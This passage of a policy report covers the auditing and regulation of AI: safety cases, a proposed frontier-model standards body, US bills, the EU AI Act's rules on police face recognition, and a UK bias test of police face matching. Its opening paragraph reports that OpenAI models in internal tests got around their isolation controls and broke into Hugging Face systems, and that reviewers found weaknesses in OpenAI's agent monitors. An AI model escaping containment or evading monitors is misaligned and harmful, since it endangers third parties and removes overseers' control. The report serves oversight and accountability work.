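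Two events in 2026 bear on those arguments. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models, running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests, got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The second argument therefore failed. METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the software OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI reports that it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

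Academic critics worry less about the idea of a safety case than about how AI companies carry it out. Feakins and colleagues criticise the late start. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson described a more general problem in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), which is that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them look for ways it could fail.

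The loss of a British Nimrod surveillance plane illustrates her point. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case had been completed only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, and an independent adviser had not stopped them.

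Outside reviewers of AI companies have sometimes been tougher. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report on AI doing AI research, and found that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had partly relied on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. By November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research in this way.

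OpenAI now also has outside reviewers on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But these arrangements are voluntary, so another company could refuse them or drop them after an unwelcome finding.

### Demis Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent body to review frontier models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that supervises American brokers. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of those rules and can overturn the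 penalties.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an AI standards body under similar federal supervision. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board, and AI companies would provide most of its funding. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. Non-frontier models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

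At first, companies would voluntarily share frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety measures. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition for selling any model in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough. Government supervision could be very important for this, because rivals who privately agreed to slow down might break competition law.

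The proposal quickly won praise from industry leaders, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration and rival companies for months and hoped to have the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations took this as a sign that the United States was about to design an AI regulator.

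Defining the frontier by benchmark scores avoids a weakness of the Future of Life Institute's compute cap, since a company could not escape review by training more efficiently. The 30-day limit is a bigger problem, because an AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks and an AAL-2 audit takes months. A body that first saw a model 30 days before release could do little more than AAL-1, though it could do better if its staff already knew the company well from earlier reviews.

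A review before release would also come too late for some risks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the company's internal tests, when a reviewer working on Hassabis's schedule might not yet have seen the models. METR's estimate likewise depends on models that Anthropic was using but had not released. Hassabis says the body would encourage good practices in general, including strong cybersecurity and checks on important employees, but Brundage and his co-authors would include internal use in the audit itself.

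### Congress and the states

Members of Congress have mostly proposed a government regulator rather than an industry-funded one. As of 4 December 2026, there were three major proposals, none yet law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

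The bills differ in how much they would demand of companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which resembles the last stage of Hassabis's plan. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. This would address companies' internal use of models better than a review before release, but most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months.

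Some state laws already apply, and none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it, though they don't have to use any. An earlier California bill would have required a yearly independent audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, and the European Union imposes its own duties on the same companies.

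California defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer. If he counted operations the way the law does, many of the most capable models on sale are not legally frontier models, and the law does not require a published report on each of them. The company still has company-wide duties if it has trained even one model above the limit.

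In December 2025, by contrast, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A single national standard would help companies, which often complain that they cannot follow 50 sets of rules, but it would be a bad trade for the public if it were weaker than California's.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies pay their own ISO 42001 certifiers and can choose a different one next time. Boeing's case was more extreme, since its own employees did much of the checking for the FAA. Auditors who depend on a client may hesitate to report bad news even if their fee is the same whatever they find.

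An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence for this. Each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, even where the true figure was higher. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

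An AI standards body could copy most of this by collecting a levy from the companies and assigning the auditors itself. Brundage and his co-authors want progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would forbid audited companies from paying their auditors. In the meantime, they suggest limiting how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client. Other industries often use 10 or 15 per cent as a warning level, though that may be impractical with so few frontier companies.

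Reviewers can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. METR took no fee from Anthropic, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A legal right of access would reduce this dependence more than changing how reviewers are paid, because companies could then not punish critical reviewers by denying them access.

### Who controls the standards body

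Hassabis's body would get most of its money from the companies it supervised, and would at first consult them in developing its tests. The history of FINRA gives some reason for concern. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had been vice-chairman of FINRA's predecessor. FINRA pointed out that it had no authority over the part of Madoff's business where the fraud took place, but its own inquiry found that examiners had come across facts that deserved a closer look.

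Hassabis's answer is to put independent experts on the board, have the government supervise the body, and eventually let its staff write secret tests without the companies' help. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead recommends another American model, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting fraud in 2002 to check the auditors of listed companies. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants. A compulsory fee funds it, so the firms it inspects cannot threaten to withhold money. An AI equivalent would accredit auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

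Even that board has struggled to stay independent of the firms it inspects. The accounting firm KPMG hired several of its employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, which let KPMG staff revise those files in advance. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI companies could face the same temptation, because advance knowledge of secret tests would let them train a model to pass. They also compete with auditors for the same few experts. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Brundage and his co-authors recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Because long waits would be hard to impose in such a small field, they would let recent employees of AI companies take narrow technical roles but not lead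 an audit.

Smaller companies worry instead that the leading ones will write rules to keep them out. Exempting models below the frontier helps most start-ups, but a newcomer that caught up would have to submit its model to a body largely funded by its established rivals. This is a good reason for the government to appoint at least a majority of the board.

### Standards that keep up

An ISO standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication, because experts and national delegations have to reach consensus. ISO then reviews it about every five years. This pace suits products such as car seats better than frontier AI. Researchers at Oxford University have concluded that traditional standards bodies should not set standards for frontier AI at all. A test that experts agreed on in 2023 would by now be either trivially easy for the best models or aimed at the wrong dangers.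 METR found a mild form of this problem at Anthropic, where the leading models already score close to the maximum on a growing number of benchmarks.

The body Hassabis proposes would update its tests about every three months and drop those that had become too easy. This is much faster than ISO's process, but fewer people would have time to check each test for mistakes, and results from different quarters would be hard to compare. ISO's slowness has benefits where the subject changes slowly. How a company should investigate an accident or handle a conflict of interest will probably not change much in three years. It seems sensible to leave those matters to ordinary standards and make a specialised body responsible for testing what new models can do.

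Brundage and his co-authors similarly want auditors to check each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases when they happen, and continuously monitor the behaviour of deployed systems with software. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse when one of them changed. For example, a certificate for a model without web access would lapse on the day the company switched web access on. Most changes are less clear-cut. A company may adjust a filter or retrain part of a model several times a month, and auditors have not agreed how large a change has to be before they must start again.

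## The EU AI Act: certification for suppliers, limits and exemptions for the state

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets broad requirements for AI systems and leaves standards bodies to work out the technical details, as European law does for toys and lifts. The standards take years to write, and they were so late that in July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties that depend on them. The Act also restricts how police may use AI, but it exempts armies and intelligence services.

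Unlike the Future of Life Institute's tiers, the Act classifies AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few practices. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that keeps regulated products such as medical devices safe, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and policing. The makers of these systems must manage risks, look for bias in their data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act gives no figure for accuracy, so what counts as "appropriate" depends largely on the standards.

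### How a standard gains legal force

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, companies that follow it benefit from a presumption of conformity. This means that authorities assume the companies meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence to the contrary. Companies may comply in another way, but they have to show that their method meets those requirements.

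In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, for AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Experts from the national bodies draft the standards in a joint committee, and the national bodies then comment and vote. The Commission reviews the standards before citing them.

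The presumption covers only the subject of the standard. Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows a harmonised standard on quality management. Authorities will presume that the company has proper procedures for testing, keeping records and handling complaints, but not that its software treats men and women equally, because that falls under other requirements.

Most makers of high-risk systems for sensitive uses will assess themselves. A company that makes hiring software checks its own procedures and documents, signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on its product and enters it in an EU database. A child car seat gets more outside scrutiny, since a laboratory must crash-test it before it goes on sale. The preamble to the Act gives professional certifiers' limited experience with this kind of risk as one reason for allowing self-assessment. That was reasonable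 in 2024, but certifiers will gain experience slowly if companies don't have to hire them.

### Missed deadlines and a postponement

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025. The Commission later gave them until the end of August, and they missed that deadline too. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, including permission to publish a standard without the usual final vote if it had already passed an earlier vote.

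The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was approved in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a larger set of standards for makers of AI systems in every sector. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that it gained legal force on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. No other standard from the request had reached that stage. Companies therefore had a harmonised standard for how to organise their testing, but none for how accurate their systems had to be.

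The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date.

| AI system | Who assesses it before sale | Original start of duties | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Its maker | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Face matching for police | Its maker, if harmonised standards cover every requirement and the maker follows them; otherwise a public authority | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
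| Medical device with AI as a safety component | Usually an outside body, under the law on medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Sources give different dates for this regulation's adoption because the process had several stages. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council, which represents national governments, on 29 June. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists 8 July, the date of signature. The text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

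According to the preamble, late standards and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. Small companies had the best case for a delay, because they usually can't pay lawyers to interpret terms such as "appropriate" accuracy, as large firms can. But the Act did not make the duties conditional on standards, and people rejected for a job or a loan by an algorithm now have to wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed letting the duties start earlier if the standards were ready. Parliament and Council instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but give industry less reason to finish the standards quickly.

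The delay also affects systems sold after the new date. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before that date may keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This rule suits products such as lifts better than software, which is updated often, but it gives companies a reason to bring products to market in the autumn of 2027. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that bought face-matching software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the Act's rules on logging, accuracy and human oversight applied.

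### Confidential drafts

Some choices in these standards are political, such as how much more often a system may make mistakes about women than about men. Outsiders have trouble following these decisions. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that confidentiality requirements apply to all ongoing projects and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details.

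Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found that more than half of the joint committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission answered that it was not responsible for how the standards were drafted, according to MLex's *EU Commission says it's not responsible for drafting AI law standards*.

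The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of a standard before approving it and is trying to involve more civil society groups. But she stressed that procedures for designing measures so important to EU law should be transparent, and suggested how the Commission could encourage this. Two days later her office published the outcome as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

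This was milder than the complainants had hoped, and the Commission does not have to follow suggestions. Confidentiality may let engineers from rival firms discuss the weaknesses of their products more openly. The public can comment on a draft before the national bodies vote, but by then most of the bargaining is over, and a reader cannot tell which company asked for a looser limit or why the others agreed. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have released harmonised standards for toys to two campaign groups, because such standards are part of EU law. The ruling helps people read finished standards but does not help them influence a draft.

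### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards for high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act's separate rules for these models began to apply in August 2025. A standard could not have been ready by then, and researchers still disagreed about how to test a model for the most serious risks. Lawmakers had therefore provided for a code of practice that companies could use until a harmonised standard existed. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

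Every maker of a general-purpose model has to document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the EU's rules probably cover many efficient models that California's law leaves out. Under the code, makers of such models assess the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They normally also have to let independent evaluators test it. A company that searches for qualified evaluators and finds none may go ahead without them, so the shortage of auditors can legally excuse companies from independent testing.

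OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that signs can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but signing does not create a presumption of conformity. Regulation 2026/1744 confirms this and cites the code's "limited legal effect" as a reason the Commission no longer needs to approve it by a formal legal act. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties and must explain to the Commission how it meets them.

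The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough, it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

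These powers are stronger than anything in the voluntary arrangements between AI companies and their reviewers. But the Commission does not approve models before release, and its rules cover models that companies place on the European market. A company that used a new model only for its own research could argue that the rules did not yet apply.

### Live face recognition by police

Policing is the one area where the Act limits the customer as strictly as the supplier. It bans police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places, which in practice mostly means live facial recognition: comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist as they pass a camera. There are three exceptions, and police may rely on one only where it is strictly necessary:

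- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify a person suspected of a serious crime from a fixed list

For suspects, the crime must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The list includes murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not ordinary theft.

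Each exception applies only in countries that have passed their own law allowing it, which may be stricter than the Act. Police then need approval for each use from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency they may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. They must also limit the time, the place and the people sought, and assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. Nobody may suffer legal consequences because of the software's output alone.

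The limit on whom police may look for also makes the alerts more reliable. In the earlier example, each comparison has a one in ten million chance of a false match. If a million people pass the cameras and the watchlist holds 10,000 faces, police can expect about 1,000 false alerts. If they are looking for one missing child, they can expect 0.1, so they could use a lower match threshold. But the cameras would still scan a million people to find one child, so the Act requires a judge or an independent authority to decide whether the search is justified.

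Civil liberties groups object that a city needs the same cameras and software for a rare, lawful search as for permanent surveillance. They argue that once a city has bought the equipment, officials will look for more reasons to use it. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a ban without exceptions. National governments insisted on the exceptions, and had the better argument about abducted children, since an hour's delay can matter and few people would object to a search. The case for the third exception is weaker, since police can often find a suspect through phones, bank cards or witnesses.

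The ban has several gaps. It applies to using such systems, not to making or selling them, so a European company may export a system that European police could not lawfully use. It also doesn't cover a supermarket that scans for shoplifters for its own purposes, though data protection law does. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the police bans rest on the EU's powers over data protection, while most of the Act rests on its powers over trade. As a result, Ireland and Denmark, which have opted out of much EU policy on justice and policing, do not have to apply the police bans in full.

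The largest gap concerns recorded images. Retrospective facial recognition, the searching of a stored image of an unknown person against a database of known faces, is legal but classed as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a search generally stops being "real-time" once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Police who want to identify people at a demonstration can therefore wait until they have left. From December 2027, police will need approval within 48 hours for many such searches, but not for an initial identification of a suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. The Act will also forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

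### Crime prediction and secret registration

The Commission's original proposal contained four bans, and the final Act had eight. One addition forbids building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Another concerns predictions that a person will commit a crime. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on how the list grew, credits data protection authorities and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in defending fundamental rights during the negotiations.

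Police may not use AI to predict, solely from a person's profile or personality traits, whether that person will commit a crime. For example, they may not use a program that rates a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address, debts and friends. They may use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. If a witness saw the man leave a burgled house, officers may use software to help check his movements.

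The ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling, so a police force might add one old arrest to the profile and argue that the ban no longer applied. A court could reject that argument, since a ten-year-old arrest is weak evidence that someone will commit a burglary next week, but only if the case reached court. The Commission's guidelines also leave most predictions about places outside the ban. Police may use a program to forecast burglaries in a particular street, although the officers sent there will then stop the people who live in it. Supporters of the narrow wording reply that detectives have always formed suspicions from incomplete information, and that a wider ban could rule out useful tools for deciding which domestic violence victims need protection first.

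Police software that is legal but high-risk still needs a conformity assessment. For face matching and other biometric systems, the maker may do this itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover every requirement. Otherwise the system needs an outside assessment, and if the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public body must carry it out. In most countries this will be the data protection authority. The maker therefore cannot choose a lenient certifier, as the factories in Gujarat could, but the same authority will later supervise the system and may hesitate to criticise one it has approved. This independent check will become optional once CEN and CENELEC finish the standards that the EU has been waiting for, because makers of police face recognition that follow them would be allowed to certify their own systems.

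The Act has further exceptions for police. Two trained people normally have to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but a country may waive this requirement for police and border officers if it considers the rule disproportionate. In an emergency, police may start using a high-risk system that nobody has assessed and request permission during or just after use.

The public database of high-risk systems also has a closed section for policing, migration and border control. Only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read it, and its entries omit how the software works and the details of any certificate. Keeping some facts secret is sensible, because a smuggler who knows which software each border crossing uses can choose a different crossing. But revealing that the national police own a face-matching system from a certain company, and that an independent body found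 it accurate, seems unlikely to help smugglers and would be very useful to defence lawyers and journalists.

It is still unclear how strictly authorities will enforce the bans, which took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) reports that no authority had announced any action under the bans a year after they took effect, and describes enforcement as scattered among many national bodies. Companies that break a ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, but each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

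### Hungary and France

In March 2025, soon after the Act's limits on facial recognition took effect, Hungary's parliament made it easier for police to ban Pride marches, on the ground that they harm children. It also allowed facial recognition for all petty offences, including attending a banned march, for which participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). None of the Act's exceptions covers the use of facial recognition for such offences.

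In Hungary, police send a picture to a forensic institute, which compares it with the photographs in official records. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe and other groups argued that this could happen fast enough to count as real-time, which would make it illegal. If the search took place the next day, the ban would probably not apply, and the duties for retrospective searches had not yet taken effect. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June. Police later said they would not take action against participants, so no court had to decide which rules applied.

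Human rights law gives clearer protection in such a case. *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a protester. Police used facial recognition to identify him from pictures posted online, and apparently to find him in the metro a few days later. The Court found violations of his rights to private life and free expression. It held that using facial recognition against a peaceful protester was not justified in a democratic society, so it did not need to decide how accurate the software was or how long the search took.

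France avoided the ban by designing a system that does not identify anyone. For the 2024 Olympics, a special law let police and transport companies use software that looks for eight kinds of event in camera footage, including abandoned bags, crowd surges, fires and people entering closed areas. The law forbade facial recognition. An official evaluation found the software fairly good at detecting people in closed areas but poor at detecting abandoned objects. In railway stations, about 62 per cent of 270 alerts for abandoned objects were false, and staff considered only 21 useful.

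The French approach limits the harm from a mistake, because a false alert about a bag does not lead police to stop the wrong person. But La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, argues that software that analyses how people move still treats everyone in view as a suspect, and that a later government could add face recognition to the same cameras. The trial was due to end in March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it, but the Constitutional Council struck the extension down because lawmakers had attached it to an unrelated bill. The government then put a new extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. These repeated attempts at extension partly support the group's concern, although France had not added face recognition to the trial.

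### The exemption for national security and defence

No part of the Act, including its bans, applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (DLA Piper, 2025). The exemption depends on the AI's purpose, so a private contractor that uses AI to watch a border for an intelligence service is exempt too.

Suppose a company sells one face-matching program to the police and the domestic intelligence service. The company must meet the Act's requirements for the program because the police are among the intended customers. The police must follow the rules on live use, and need a judge's approval to search a crowd for a murder suspect. The intelligence service may use the program to search the same crowd for foreign agents without any approval under the Act. If the company had built the program only for the intelligence service, the company would not have to meet the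 requirements.

The main legal argument for the exemption is that the EU had little choice. Its founding treaty leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and governments would not have accepted an Act that ignored this. In 2020 the Court of Justice limited that clause by holding that EU privacy law applies to telephone companies even when a government orders them to keep data for national security. The AI Act's exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", which seems designed to prevent a similar ruling. According to documents obtained by the journalists' group Investigate Europe, France pushed hard for a broad exemption during the negotiations.

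There are also practical arguments for exempting military and intelligence systems. A conformity assessment creates detailed records of what a system can do and when it fails, which would be valuable to foreign intelligence services. Armies facing an immediate threat may need to use a new system before its assessment is complete. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies to national security, and many countries have parliamentary committees or special courts that oversee their intelligence services. Supporters can reasonably argue that these bodies understand intelligence work better than organisations that certify products such as lifts and hiring software.

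The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and responsible for the Convention, included similar exemptions in its own AI treaty. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. Countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence. The human rights condition adds little, because it mostly repeats duties the signatories already had.

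Critics worry most about who decides what counts as national security. The Act does not define the term, and governments, including Hungary's, have used it broadly. In *Szabó and Vissy v Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found that Hungarian law let a minister order secret surveillance of almost anyone without a judge's approval. In 2021 journalists reported that Pegasus, a program that takes over a person's phone, had been aimed at Hungarian reporters and lawyers. Hungary's data protection authority examined the cases and concluded that the surveillance was lawful and served national security. This formal oversight rested on the kind of law that the Court had already criticised, and the people affected had learned of the surveillance only from journalists.

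This example weakens the argument that other safeguards make the Act unnecessary, at least in countries where those safeguards are poor. Secrecy, the other argument, is a reason to keep inspections confidential rather than to forgo them. Governments can already register systems in the closed section of the database without telling the public, and inspectors with security clearance already examine secret files and weapons.

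The treaty argument is much stronger, and it means national parliaments would have to act. They could leave the oversight of operations to existing bodies and still require evidence that the software works. An intelligence service needs to know the error rates of the face-matching software it buys as much as a police force does. It could require an independent test in the contract without telling the laboratory whom it plans to look for.

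## Testing a police algorithm for bias: the UK Police National Database

The British government has already paid for an independent test of the face-matching software its police use. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, found that the software produced false matches for Black and Asian people far more often than for white people. Police chiefs learned of this in 2024. They ordered a stricter setting, then withdrew the order a month later because searches were producing fewer leads.

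The software, made by the German company Cognitec, is part of the Police National Database, which combines records from forces across the United Kingdom. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, police run about 25,000 face searches a month. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's camera, a doorbell or a witness's phone. The software compares the picture with more than 19 million custody photographs and lists those that score above the match threshold. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

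Such searches can solve serious crimes. The BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software* describes how Scottish officers investigating the sexual assault of a tourist matched a picture from the attacker's messaging app to a custody photograph more than 20 years old.

### How the laboratory tested the software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. They posed for formal portraits, smartphone pictures and ordinary snapshots, and took selfies. The laboratory added one portrait of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police. It had chosen the custody images so that Asian, Black and white women and men each made up a sixth of them.

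In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the person being searched for, and the researchers counted how often the software found it. In another 3,914 searches, they left out any such picture, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned anyone.

Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it then also returns someone when the person searched for is not in the database, so a threshold is needed to avoid false matches. The table gives results for two thresholds on Cognitec's scale. The false-match columns apply to searches for people who are not in the database.

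| Person in the search picture | False positive rate at 0.8 | Expected false matches per 1,000 searches at 0.8 | Right person found at 0.8 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 4 | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| All volunteers | 2.7% | 27 | 99.0% | 91.9% |

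At a threshold of 0.9, the false positive rate was zero for every group, but the software missed more people, including the right person in 17 per cent of searches for Black men. A missed match does the suspect no harm, though it may harm the victim or the family of a missing person. On these pictures, 0.85 looks like a good compromise. The software found the right person in 97.4 per cent of searches, and the false positive rate was 0.2 per cent overall and 1.2 per cent for Black women.

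The exact ratios between groups are uncertain. Only 60 Black women took part, and pictures of the same woman tend to give the same result, so their actual false positive rate at 0.8 could plausibly be from 5 to 15 per cent. The rate for white people has a standard error as large as the rate itself, which suggests that all their false matches came from a single volunteer. The figure reported in newspapers, that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, is therefore very rough. But the gap between white volunteers and the others is much too large to be due to chance.

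Real searches also differ from the test, so its percentages are a poor guide to police results. The national database holds about 100 times as many photographs. If false matches grew in proportion, the 2.7 per cent at 0.8 would become an average of nearly three wrong people per search. But the laboratory's volunteers were mostly facing a good camera, while pictures from street cameras are often blurred or taken from above, which tends to lower the scores of correct matches too. In Scotland, where a report criticised the quality of custody photographs, only 2 per cent of searches produced a potential match.

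### Who becomes a suspect by mistake

A false match in this kind of search harms somebody whose custody photograph is in the database and who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The two people are usually of the same ethnic group and sex, so the risk also depends on whom the police are searching for.

The laboratory estimated the effect by assuming that search pictures had the same ethnic and gender mix as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1 per cent of the arrests in this calculation, but 9 per cent of the people whom the software wrongly ranked first at a threshold of 0.7. White men made up 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the wrong matches, which was still the largest share of any group. The laboratory points out that the mix of people in the search pictures can matter more than bias in the algorithm. The calculation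 uses the test's evenly divided database, so the real shares will differ.

### The argument over the threshold

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the journalists Wilding and Boffey used internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council to trace what happened next. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men. In September 2024 police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings, and the council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent, which at 25,000 searches a month is a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month. It acknowledged in its own documents that the higher threshold had significantly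 reduced the bias.

There is a serious case for the lower threshold. If the later checks work, an operator can rule out a wrong name on a list in a few minutes, whereas a missed match may leave a rapist free. But the strength of this argument depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, and the published figures don't separate correct matches from wrong ones.

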